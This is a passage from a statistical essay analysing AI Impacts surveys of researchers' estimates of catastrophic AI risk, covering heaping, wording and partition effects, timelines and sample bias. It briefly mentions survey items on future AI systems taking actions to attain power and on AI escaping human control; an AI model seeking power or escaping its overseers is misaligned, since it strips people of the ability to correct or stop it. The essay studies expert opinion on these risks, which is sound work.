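The difference between the medians of 5% and 10% is mostly a product of heaping, the tendency of answers to cluster on round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who received the any-cause version gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who received the loss-of-control version. Because only the second share is above half, the median is 10% for loss of control and 5% for any cause. The gap of four points is less than twice its standard error, so chance could plausibly account for it. The difference in medians depends on a few dozen answers and is weak evidence that researchers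 consider loss of control twice as likely to be catastrophic as AI in general.

The means were closer together, at 16.2% for the any-cause version, 19.4% for loss of control and 14.4% for the 100-year version. All three were well above the 9% mean for "extremely bad" in the same survey. The any-cause question and the five-outcome question both had a median of 5% in 2023, but the any-cause question had a mean almost twice as high, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% was nine points higher. Some difference is to be expected because the questions were worded differently.

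These questions are weaker evidence about change over time than the five-outcome question. Only about 150 to 160 people answered each version in 2022. In groups of that size, a share near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the median can easily land on a neighbouring round number. Concern could therefore have risen or fallen moderately between 2022 and 2023 even though the two medians did not change.

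The questions were more useful for finding out what respondents had meant by "extremely bad". Grace inferred from the 2022 answers that much of the probability they gave to that category was for disasters on the scale of human extinction, because the medians were about as high when the question named such disasters explicitly. By 2025 she was more cautious about extinction itself, writing in the FAQ that some respondents had mentioned other risks in written comments, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction.

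### Common misreadings

The 5% result is the median of the probabilities researchers gave. People sometimes misread it as the share of AI researchers who expect human extinction, a mistake AI Impacts corrected in its 2023 post. The share of respondents who considered an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not was 9% in 2022, though they were not necessarily predicting extinction.

Another mistake is to call the 5% a mean. IFLScience, reporting on the 2023 survey, wrote that the "mean prediction" was 5% and that the 100-year question had produced the same mean. Both figures were medians, and the mean for the 100-year question was 14.4%.

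The 2023 paper itself contains a smaller error. Its text puts the share of respondents who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance at 41% to 51% across the extinction questions, and IFLScience repeated the phrase. The abstract has "at least a 10% chance", which must be right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of respondents had answered more than 10%.

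In 2022 the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, but a quarter of the researchers put it at zero and nearly half put it at 10% or more. It is therefore also misleading to say that "researchers put the risk at 5%", because this suggests that they agreed.

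## Should earlier timelines have raised the risk estimates?

Researchers expected human-level AI much sooner in 2023 than in 2022, but none of the risk questions that AI Impacts repeated is about what will happen by a particular year. An earlier date should therefore raise the risk estimates only if respondents think AI is more dangerous when it arrives sooner, and they seem to be divided about that.

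### Risk with and without a deadline

The five-outcome question assumes HLMI and sets no deadline, so the answer is a conditional probability, the chance of an extremely bad outcome given that HLMI arrives, whenever that is. Expecting HLMI sooner should raise the estimated chance of such an outcome by a given date, but it should not change the answer to this question unless the earlier arrival leaves less time for necessary safety work.

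The any-cause and loss-of-control questions don't assume HLMI, so shorter timelines could raise the answers by making respondents more confident that HLMI will ever exist, but this effect is small. If a respondent who puts the risk given HLMI at 5% goes from 90% to 95% sure that HLMI will ever exist, their overall risk estimate rises from 4.5% to 4.75%. The 100-year version has a deadline, but its answers can't show a change because they come only from 2023.

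Figures with and without a deadline are easy to mix up. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, listed the 5% from the 2016 survey beside an estimate of 10% by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord was estimating the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, this century, so his figure allows for the possibility that sufficiently powerful AI won't arrive by 2100, which the survey's 5% does not. If such AI had a 65% chance of arriving by then, Ord's estimate would imply a risk of about 15% given arrival, three times the survey's median instead of twice.

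### What a deadline question would have shown

If AI can cause this kind of harm only once HLMI exists, and does so soon afterwards, then

risk by year *T* = (chance of HLMI by year *T*) × (risk given HLMI)

McAleese divides this century's risk in the same way. He treats AI as a "step risk", which spikes at a single event, rather than a "state risk", such as an asteroid strike, which builds up with every year of exposure.

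The chance of HLMI by a given year comes from the aggregate forecast. With a risk of 5% given HLMI in both surveys, the formula gives:

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2050 | about 40% | about 52% |
| Risk by 2050 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Chance of HLMI by 2100 | about 65% | about 77% |
| Risk by 2100 | 3.3% | 3.9% |

The chances of HLMI are interpolations. Grace and colleagues give only the years in which the 2022 curve reached 10% and 50% (2029 and 2060), so the 2022 column is based on the assumption that the curve had the same shape as the 2023 one, stretched over a longer period. Without that assumption, the 2022 chance could be anywhere between 10% and 50% for 2050, and anywhere above 50% for 2100. Even then, the risk could have risen by no more than about two percentage points for 2050 and 1.5 points for 2100.

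The 13-year shift would therefore have raised a typical deadline answer by about 0.6 points. People who choose between 1%, 5% and 10% are unlikely to change their answer over such a small difference, so the median would probably have stayed the same. For someone who puts the risk given HLMI at 50%, the risk by 2050 would rise more, from 20% to 26%, and such answers affect the mean. Replacing the 5% with the 2022 mean of 14% gives a rise of 1.7 points in the risk by 2050, which sampling error could still hide.

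The answers to the 100-year question fit the formula fairly well. Adamczewski calculates that the 2023 curve reaches 80% in 2110, so a deadline of 2123 should remove less than a fifth of the risk. The mean answer was 14.4%, about a ninth below the 16.2% for the any-cause version. In the 100-year version, 41% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 47% in the any-cause version.

Both assumptions behind the formula may be wrong. Harm could come long after HLMI. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years. Someone who thinks only such machines could cause extinction should put the risk by 2050 below 2.6%, and a 13-year shift would change that estimate even less. Harm could also come before HLMI. Grace and colleagues found that 73% of respondents considered it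 a substantial or extreme concern that AI might help dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. That wouldn't require machines that can do every human task.

### Does an earlier arrival make HLMI more dangerous?

The calculation so far assumes that the risk given HLMI is 5%, whatever the arrival date. The main argument against this assumption is that preparation takes time. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guessed that each further year of research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would reduce that risk by about one percentage point. On these figures, the risk would be 12% if the AI arrived in 2060 and 25% if it arrived in 2047, so the change in the HLMI forecast would have roughly doubled the risk. Laws and institutions also take years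 to build, and McAleese recommends work on AI governance as well.

McAleese calls his figures very uncertain and aims only for the right order of magnitude, but even a much weaker effect should have shown up in the surveys. A respondent whose estimate was exactly 5% and who rounded to the nearest multiple of five would answer 10% once the estimate passed 7.5%. Losing 13 years of preparation would raise it that far if each lost year added 0.2 percentage points, a fifth of McAleese's rate. The median did not move, however, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell. Either few respondents think lost time matters even that much, or something else lowered their estimates.

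McAleese also gives two reasons why an early arrival might be less dangerous than his simple calculation implies. The first is that safety researchers have to experiment on the AI systems they have. If powerful AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble those systems, and the researchers' results are more likely to apply to it. If it arrives much later and works differently, much of today's research may be irrelevant. If only the last ten years of research before arrival are useful, moving the arrival from 2060 to 2047 makes little difference, because researchers get ten useful years either way. This argument is strong when the expected arrival is decades away, but it fails once less time remains than the useful work requires.

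His other reason is that more people are likely to work on alignment as the problem comes to seem urgent, and they can work on different parts of it at the same time, though he adds that a larger field may get less out of each researcher. The surveys offer limited support for this reply. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Almost all of the increase came before the HLMI forecast moved, so shorter timelines can't explain it. However, respondents were asked about priority relative to the current level, so if society was already doing more by 2023, a steady share could still mean support for a larger effort.

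An early arrival could also have benefits that offset some of the danger. McAleese points out that a well-aligned superintelligence could protect people from other catastrophes, so every year of delay leaves them exposed for longer. This argument depends on the risk from other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology, because the risk from natural disasters is very small. He puts it at about 0.0001 percentage points a year, while he expects alignment research to reduce AI risk by one point a year. A respondent could reasonably count these benefits when answering the five-outcome question, which asks about the "overall impact" of HLMI.

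In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. If most respondents thought that losing preparation time was very dangerous, slower progress should have been more popular. But the answers don't settle how respondents think risk depends on timing, because someone could prefer faster progress for medicine or economic growth while accepting that it makes extinction somewhat more likely.

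### Do people who expect HLMI sooner give higher risks?

A better test would compare each respondent's HLMI date with their risk estimate. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable HLMI dates, and nearly all of them should also have answered the five-outcome question. In a sample of that size, even a correlation of 0.05 would be about twice its standard error. The two framings of the HLMI question would have to be analyzed separately, because they shift people's dates for reasons unrelated to risk.

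No published analysis appears to compare respondents' HLMI dates with their risk estimates, although the anonymized answers are public and Grace (2022) encouraged readers to analyse them when she announced that year's results. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data in the most detail, made timing his "sole focus". A commenter on Grace's post compared respondents' HLMI dates with their years of experience and found little or no correlation, but did not look at risk.

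Even a clear correlation between early dates and high risk estimates would be hard to interpret, because someone impressed by AI might give both without believing that an early arrival causes the danger. Asking each person for the risk if HLMI arrived in 2035 and if it arrived in 2075 would be more informative, as would checking whether people who changed their dates also changed their risk estimates.

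Grace and colleagues report that respondents with first degrees from Asia, who expected HLMI sooner than the others, gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with medians of 5% for North America and Europe. This difference would be expected if shorter timelines meant more risk. But the median on the five-outcome question was 5% in every region, and the two groups may differ in many ways besides their timelines.

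Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of these experts, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and this belief was highly correlated with their other views. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.86 and academics 3.18. However, the statement says both that AGI is distant and that it isn't worth worrying about, so agreement with it is almost certain to correlate with low concern. The respondents from industry, who numbered fewer than twenty, don't fit this pattern, since they were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too far away but more inclined to say that people overstate catastrophic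 risks.

Individuals can also expect AGI very early and yet worry little about it. According to another commenter on Grace's post, the programmer John Carmack said in 2022 that AGI had a 55% or 60% chance of arriving by 2030, but he considered safety work extremely premature. He expected AI to reach the level of a toddler first, leaving plenty of time to make it safe. The commenter disagreed, arguing that there would already be enough hardware to run a huge number of copies soon after AI reached that level.

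The formula can also be used to estimate how much of a disagreement about risk comes from dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster gave this a 75% chance by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 87%. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

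Dividing each group's estimate of extinction risk by its estimate of the chance of AGI gives about 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3.4% for the AI experts. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight, and their different timelines account for a factor of only about 1.2. The calculation is rough because it divides one median by another and only five AI experts answered the AGI question. But even if the superforecasters had given AGI half the chance that the experts did, timelines would explain only a factor of two. Most of the disagreement would still be about what happens once AGI exists.

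## How much do the answers depend on how the question is put?

The wording of the five-outcome question never changed, so a bias that adds the same amount to everyone's answer can't explain why the median stayed at 5%. But wording can also make answers change less than opinions do. Psychologists have studied one such effect, which applies to any question that asks people to fill in a list of boxes.

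### The pull toward equal shares

When people divide probability among listed outcomes, their answers are biased toward equal shares, such as 50% each for two outcomes or 20% each for five. Psychologists call this partition dependence because the answers depend on how the questioner divided up the possibilities.

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that rewording a question about the same event is enough to produce the drift toward equal shares. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't). They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. On three questions of this kind, 49% of answers to the second wording were exactly the equal share, compared with 19% of answers to the first.

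Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. The table gives median answers from their study and, for the job candidate, from the original.

| Event | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests more | Equal share under the second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day (2025) | 23.75% | 15% | 14% |
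| The hottest day is one of a set of five (2025) | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A candidate gets the job (2003) | 40% | 23% | 10% |
| A candidate gets the job (2025) | 70% | 50% | 10% |

In the second row, the longer list raised people's answers, so its effect is not simply to lower them. In the job experiment, people had read part of a recommendation letter for the candidate, so the drift also occurs when people have some evidence.

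Of the eleven comparisons Ding and Feldman made with the original results, one matched, seven showed a weaker effect the second time and three showed none. One of those three concerned a choice between two possible payments. In 2003 the wording raised the share of people who chose the riskier payment from 11% to 23%, but in 2025 it made no detectable difference.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that the bias shrank as people's knowledge of the subject grew, but still affected leading experts in decision analysis. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that people remained anchored even when the questionnaire was carefully designed.

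How a question divides a category also affects the answers. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) reported an experiment in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. People hardly noticed when branches were missing, and they gave a branch more weight when it was split in two. If AI Impacts had split "extremely bad" into one box for extinction and another for permanent dictatorship, respondents would probably have given the two together a higher probability than they gave the single box.

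### What five boxes could do to a worst-case answer

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a mixture of what the person believes and an equal share. For a question with *n* listed outcomes, a simple version is

answer = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × (1/*n*)

where *w* is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The next table uses an invented value of 0.2.

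| What the person believes | Answer with five boxes | Answer with two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| 2% | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 8% | 14% |
| 10% | 12% | 18% |

Someone who believes the risk is 1% would answer about 5%. If they had believed a year earlier that it was 0.1%, they would probably have written 5% then too, despite the tenfold difference. Using five boxes could therefore both produce a 5% answer and keep it at 5% when beliefs change.

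The 2023 survey allows a rough test, because its question about extinction from any cause has no list of outcomes. Respondents give the probability of a single event, which suggests two possibilities, so partition dependence should pull answers toward 50% and make them higher. The mean was higher, at 16.2% compared with 9% for "extremely bad". If partition dependence caused the whole gap, *w* would be 0.24 and the underlying average belief would be about 5.5%.

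But the model fits individual answers badly. If *w* were 0.24 for everyone, nobody would put less than 4.8% on the worst of the five outcomes, or less than 12% on the any-cause question. In fact, 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome less than 5%, and 53% answered less than 10% on the any-cause question. In 2022, a quarter put the worst outcome at zero. A large share of respondents evidently resisted the pull, so at most it raised the answers of the rest.

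Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, which is another reason to doubt a strong effect. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which proposes a theory of how people judge probabilities, predicts that the pull toward 20% is greatest when people know least. Respondents who had thought little about AI risk should then have given higher answers, closer to 20%. This evidence isn't conclusive, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

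AI Impacts could directly measure how the choice of outcomes affects the answers by giving a random half of respondents a different set. It randomizes the framing of its timing questions for this reason, but it asked the five-outcome question in only one form.

### Does naming loss of control raise the answer?

AI Impacts assigned the three extinction questions at random, which makes them a small experiment on wording. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the broader any-cause version.

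When AI Impacts published the 2022 results, it suggested that the difference could be noise or the result of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. A disaster with a named cause is easier to imagine than one with no details, so people may rate it as more probable, even though adding a detail cannot make it more likely.

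The larger 2023 samples suggest that noise could account for most of the difference. The share giving at least 10% was 51% for loss of control and 47% for any cause, and the standard error of the gap is

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,321 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 661) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. If the two wordings had no effect, random assignment would still produce a gap of four points or more about one time in eleven. If about ten of the 661 people who received the loss-of-control version had answered 5% instead of 10%, both versions would have had a median of 5%.

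A small wording effect remains possible, since the means differ in the same direction as the medians, and the medians came out in the same order in two separate samples. It is odd that the loss-of-control answers weren't lower, because respondents also see other routes to disaster, such as engineered viruses. Many may have read "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a description of AI risk in general.

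Respondents seem to have paid more attention to the deadline. The share giving a probability of at least 10% was six percentage points lower in the 100-year version than in the any-cause version. That gap is about two and a half times its standard error, and it is in the expected direction, since extinction within 100 years can't be more likely than extinction at any time.

### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

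In 2023 a claim spread that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The 2022 survey was widely known by then, and AI Impacts lists articles citing it in the *New York Times*, the *Economist*, *Vox* and *Politico*, among others.

Only one result from that survey matches the claim. The loss-of-control version had a median of exactly 10%, which means that at least half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more. The any-cause version had a median of 5%, so it can't be the source. On the five-outcome question, nearly half (48%) gave at least 10%, but the category was "extremely bad" outcomes, not extinction. The claim therefore appears to rest on the 162 people who received the loss-of-control version, out of 738 who took the survey.

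The 2023 survey asked four times as many people the same question and got 51%, so the result for that question has held up well. But it is still the highest result from the four risk questions. Grace and colleagues give a range of 38% to 51%, depending on the question, which is a fairer summary than "half".

The claim also leaves out the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and nobody knows how many respondents would have given 10% for extinction alone.

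### Percentages and long odds

The largest known wording effect in this area comes from an experiment reported in 2023 by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT. College graduates who estimated existential risk as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

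If researchers are as sensitive to format as these graduates, the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys is very weak evidence of how large they think the risk is. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents might show a similar effect, though they expect training in quantitative subjects to reduce it.

In the October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts gave several reasons for thinking that this isn't a big problem. One was that a person with a tiny number in mind would write 0% or 1%. Grace also pointed out that, to her knowledge, researchers had seen the effect only once, and that it was extreme and surprising. Even if others replicated it, she added, someone would still have to show that the lower answers were more reliable. She also expected that, if the effect were common and lasting, people who thought more about AI risk would come across other rare events and cut their estimates drastically. But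 respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

Her point about reliability is a good one. The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, and a list of very rare events may lead respondents to think the right answer is very small. The graduates' median estimate of existential risk was one fiftieth of the chance given in the examples for being killed by lightning. That could be their considered opinion, but they could equally have chosen a number to fit the list.

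The 0% or 1% argument also has some support. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier poll in which Americans estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, while the median was around 15%. Apparently, people who consider the risk very small do give very low percentages, as did the AI researchers who answered 0%.

The argument from further thought is the weakest. People who find AI risk plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it, so their higher estimates may have led to their interest. Someone can also read about AI for years without comparing its risks with the risk of being struck by lightning. A better test would be to run the experiment on AI researchers and vary the examples and the answer format separately.

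For now, the AI Impacts answers are best treated as evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously. They are poor evidence that researchers believe the risk is closer to 5% than to, say, 0.5%.

### What respondents mean by "extremely bad"

Even a respondent with a precise probability in mind has to decide which futures count. AI Impacts explained in the FAQ that it added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to the extinction questions because it was interested in any future that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of an answer reflects the risk of extinction and how much reflects the risk of disempowerment.

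Because the medians were similar, Grace and colleagues suggested that "extremely bad" may mostly have meant extinction or similar disempowerment, but medians easily coincide when respondents answer in round numbers. Extinction and permanent disempowerment should be a subset of extremely bad outcomes, so their probability should be lower, yet the any-cause mean was seven percentage points higher than the mean for extremely bad outcomes.

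One explanation besides partition dependence is that some respondents don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad. Suppose a researcher expects machines to end up making every important decision while people live long and comfortable lives. The researcher might count this as permanent and severe disempowerment on the extinction question but as "on balance good" on the five-outcome question. Question order may also matter, since the extinction question came at the end of the survey, after people had spent a quarter of an hour thinking about AI.

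In written comments, a number of respondents described similarly bad or disempowering outcomes, which AI Impacts took as some evidence that literal extinction accounts for little of the probability. It is hard to tell how little, because only some respondents received the open questions, and AI Impacts says it read some of the comments, without giving a count. People may also be more likely to write about a risk that the question hasn't already named.

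In 2023, about 650 respondents estimated how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance, and it is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction. In answer to another question, 73% of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Most people would consider permanent, worldwide control of this kind extremely bad, but humanity would survive it.

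Journalists who shorten the result to "a 5% risk of extinction" may therefore mislead readers about the kind of danger researchers have in mind. This matters because a permanent dictatorship and a machine that escapes control call for different measures.

### Which wording effects could hold the median steady?

Using the loss-of-control version of the question instead of the any-cause version could only affect the level of the answers, since AI Impacts repeated each version unchanged and reported it separately. Asking for a percentage instead of "1 in X" could also only affect the level, as long as it changes everyone's answer by the same amount or the same factor.

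Asking for percentages could also keep the median stable if people use "5%" as a stock reply for anything unlikely but possible. The college graduates presumably knew much less about AI than the researchers, yet their median was also 5% when they answered in percentages, as we would expect if 5% were a stock reply. The 15% median in the American poll is evidence against this, although the questions differed.

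Partition dependence would raise low answers and make answers change less than beliefs do. The second effect is modest on its own. With *w* at 0.24, a respondent whose belief rose by ten percentage points would raise their answer by 7.6 points. The effect is strong only for people with very low estimates, who could come to believe the risk is several times higher without moving their answers to the next round number.

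The vagueness of "extremely bad" could also hide changes in researchers' views. If they became more worried about dictatorship and less worried about extinction, the total for the category might stay the same. Or they could have come to interpret the phrase differently, even though its wording stayed the same. No published result from the surveys tests either possibility.

The answers changed between surveys despite these effects. With the same wording and answer boxes, the mean for the worst outcome rose and then fell back, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell between 2022 and 2023. The pull toward equal shares and the preference for round numbers can make a rise in concern look smaller or hide it, but they cannot turn it into a fall. Unless respondents in 2023 understood the question differently, the fall must come from a change in what researchers believed or in which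 researchers answered.

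## Could changes in who answered hide a change of opinion?

Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer, which would make the 5% estimate too high. If this bias stayed the same from year to year, it would largely cancel out when readers compare surveys. But the mix of people who answer may have changed between surveys, which could hide a real change of opinion or make it look as if opinion had changed when it hadn't.

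Most criticisms of the sample give little reason to doubt the 5% figure. It is less certain that the share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell between 2022 and 2023, mainly because a quarter of the 2022 participants did not answer the question.

### How recruitment differed

The team did not mention risk in any of the survey invitations. In 2016, Grace and colleagues offered a financial reward for a survey that took about 12 minutes.

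For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tested whether payment raised the response rate. They invited two random pilot groups, each 5% of the list, and offered $50 to only one. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Their paper gives such details only for 2023, though AI Impacts says it has experimented with the payment amount over the years.

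Payment attracts people who have little interest in the subject. If the 2022 survey paid less, its respondents may have been more interested, and perhaps more worried. The pilot could help to test this because it assigned people to the paid and unpaid groups at random. If the paid group gave lower risk estimates than the unpaid group, payment would be changing the kind of person who takes part. Grace and colleagues report only how payment affected the response rate.

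The survey schedules also differed. The 2022 survey stayed open for more than seven weeks, while most people on the 2023 list had nine days and received four reminders in that time. Reminders make a large difference to response rates. In 2022, AI Impacts got responses from 8% to 9% of people when it tried out invitations, and from about 17% after several reminders. Even so, the two surveys had similar response rates.

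### The four added venues

Grace and colleagues report that 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original venues, and that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The percentage is 1,895 of 3,270 people, a total that includes 492 who opened the survey but answered nothing. Of the NeurIPS and ICML group, 529 had also published at an added venue.

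The published comparison covers only timing. Forecasts by people from the original venues differed from everyone else's by three months for HLMI and about six years for FAOL. All but two of the task forecasts differed by less than seven months.

No similar table exists for the risk questions, but a calculation shows how different the new venues would have to be. Suppose that opinion at NeurIPS and ICML had not changed, so that 48% of respondents from those conferences still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The whole sample could then come out at 38% only if the figure for everyone else was about 24%:

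0.58 × 48% + 0.42 × 24% ≈ 38%

The two groups agree closely about HLMI, so it would be surprising if one were half as likely as the other to give such an answer. A rise at the original venues from 48% to 55% would be hidden only if the figure for everyone else were about 15%. The added venues could plausibly account for one or two percentage points of the fall, but hardly for all ten. AI Impacts could settle the question by publishing the risk answers by venue.

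### The people who left early in 2022

Drop-out is a more serious problem. In 2023, 2,650 of the 2,778 respondents (95%) finished the survey, but in 2022 only 536 of 738 (73%) did. Only 559 of the 2022 respondents answered the five-outcome question, so the published 48% leaves out the other 179.

Most of the people who did not answer the question about the long-run effects of HLMI appear to have left the survey before reaching it. Grace and colleagues write that the question was in every participant's survey, and that more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. At most 621 people can therefore have seen this one, and at least 117 did not reach it. Grace and colleagues also count 711 people who answered the timing questions, so at least 152 people gave a date or a probability for some milestone but no view on HLMI's long-run effects.

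Some of the gaps may instead come from how questions were assigned. According to AI Impacts, people who had taken an earlier survey got the same questions again, in a slightly longer questionnaire, rather than a new random selection.

About 268 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2022. The next table shows how their share of the answers would have changed if the 179 people who didn't answer had done so.

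| Share of the missing people who would have given at least 10% | Share of all 738 participants |
|---|---|
| 48%, the same as those who answered | 48% |
| 38%, the same as the 2023 respondents | 46% |
| 23% | 42% |
| 0% | 36% |

If none of the people missing in 2022 would have given 10% or more, there is no fall from 2022 to 2023, because treating the few missing answers from 2023 in the same way gives 37% for that year. Even if the people missing in 2022 were about half as likely to give 10% or more as those who answered, the 2022 share would be 42%, close enough to the 2023 figure that chance could explain the difference.

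People who left early may have been less worried, because a researcher who finds questions about superhuman machines silly is more likely to give up on them and probably also thinks the risk is low. But most of the missing people left before they reached the question that mentions extinction, so they can't have been objecting to that question and may just have been busy. In its FAQ, AI Impacts dismisses the idea that drop-out biased the results, but its argument relies on the 95% completion rate from 2023 and doesn't apply to 2022.

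Drop-out could therefore have exaggerated the fall, or even created it, but it can't be hiding much of a rise. Even if every missing person in 2022 would have answered below 10% and every missing person in 2023 would have answered 10% or more, the share answering 10% or more would have risen only from 36% to 40%.

### A check from the extinction questions

The extinction questions are a check on all these explanations because they went to people in the same two samples. They also came at the end of the survey, so the people who left early in 2022 are missing from these answers too. If the 2022 sample had too many worried people, for whatever reason, these answers should have fallen in 2023 as well.

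The mean answers to the two versions of the extinction question hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. The mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2% for the any-cause version and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% for the loss-of-control version. Each change has a standard error of about two percentage points. A fall of two or three points could have gone undetected, but the two results together are hard to reconcile with a fall of five points, which is how far the mean for "extremely bad" dropped.

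A less worried sample is therefore a poor explanation for the lower answers to the five-outcome question, unless researchers' concern rose at the same time by just enough to keep the extinction answers level. The same evidence makes it doubtful that researchers in general became less worried between 2022 and 2023. Something specific to the five-outcome question may have lowered the answers.

The fall may be due to a change in the questions that came earlier in the survey. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, half of the 2023 respondents answered new questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Thinking about lesser harms may have led people to move some probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad", which had a higher median in 2023 than in 2022. To explain the whole fall, however, the new questions would have had to lower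 the share giving at least 10% by twenty percentage points in the half that saw them, which would be a large effect for a change in question order. Because the software chose that half at random, comparing it with the other half would measure the effect directly.

### A field that keeps changing

Even if everyone contacted had responded, each survey would have covered a different group of people. The team contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and about 4,271 in 2022. The 2022 group was only half of those eligible, so the full list would have had about 8,500 names. If every author contacted in 2016 had still been publishing at these conferences in 2021, they would have made up less than a fifth of that list.

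The median stayed steady from 2016 to 2022, but largely different groups answered the two surveys, so we can infer little from it about whether individual researchers changed their minds. Early researchers might have become more worried while those who joined later were calmer, or the reverse. The "matched panel" from 2022 could show which happened, but AI Impacts' page on that survey includes no results from the panel.

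Newcomers could also have affected the results between 2022 and 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, noticed that the 2023 respondents generally chose more moderate answers, and suggested that this might be because new people had entered the field and AI had become mainstream. One of his examples was that the share of respondents who called giving an advanced AI system the right goal "among the most important problems in the field" fell from 21% to 13%.

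But the 2022 and 2023 surveys drew on authors who published in 2021 and 2022 respectively, which leaves little time for turnover. If the share of established authors who gave 10% or more had stayed at 48%, newcomers would have had to make up at least a fifth of the 2023 sample to bring the overall share down to 38%, even if none of them gave 10% or more.

The answers by experience also point the other way, since they suggest that an influx of newcomers should raise the risk estimates slightly. Of the people who had been in their field for at least five years, 54% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of the full sample. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so the figure for people with less experience must be around 61%. Even if the less experienced group's share of the sample grew by twenty percentage points, the overall figure would rise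 by only about 1.5 points.

The regional mix also changed a little. Among people whose background the team could identify, about 33% of the 2016 respondents had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with about 39% of those who gave an HLMI forecast in 2023. In 2023, respondents with Asian degrees expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others, so a shift of six percentage points would bring the average date forward by less than a year. These respondents also gave a higher median on the extinction questions, so the change in the regional mix can't explain a fall in concern.

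### Does the sample make the 5% too high?

Published criticisms of the sample have mostly concerned the level of the estimates. Sundin, for example, objected in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that the famous result came from a question with a "response rate of four percent". That roughly matches the 162 people who answered the loss-of-control version in 2022, out of the 4,271 whom AI Impacts contacted.

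But most of the people in Sundin's calculation never had a chance to answer that version. Assigning it to a random subset makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The relevant response rate is the survey's overall 17%.

AI Impacts replies that even the 15% response rate in 2023 is typical for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys from 2003, in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This is a fair answer to the charge that the survey was badly run, but a survey with a typical response rate can still be biased. The 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance in 2023 were 8% to 9% of everyone the team reached. Whether they are representative of the rest depends on why the others didn't answer.

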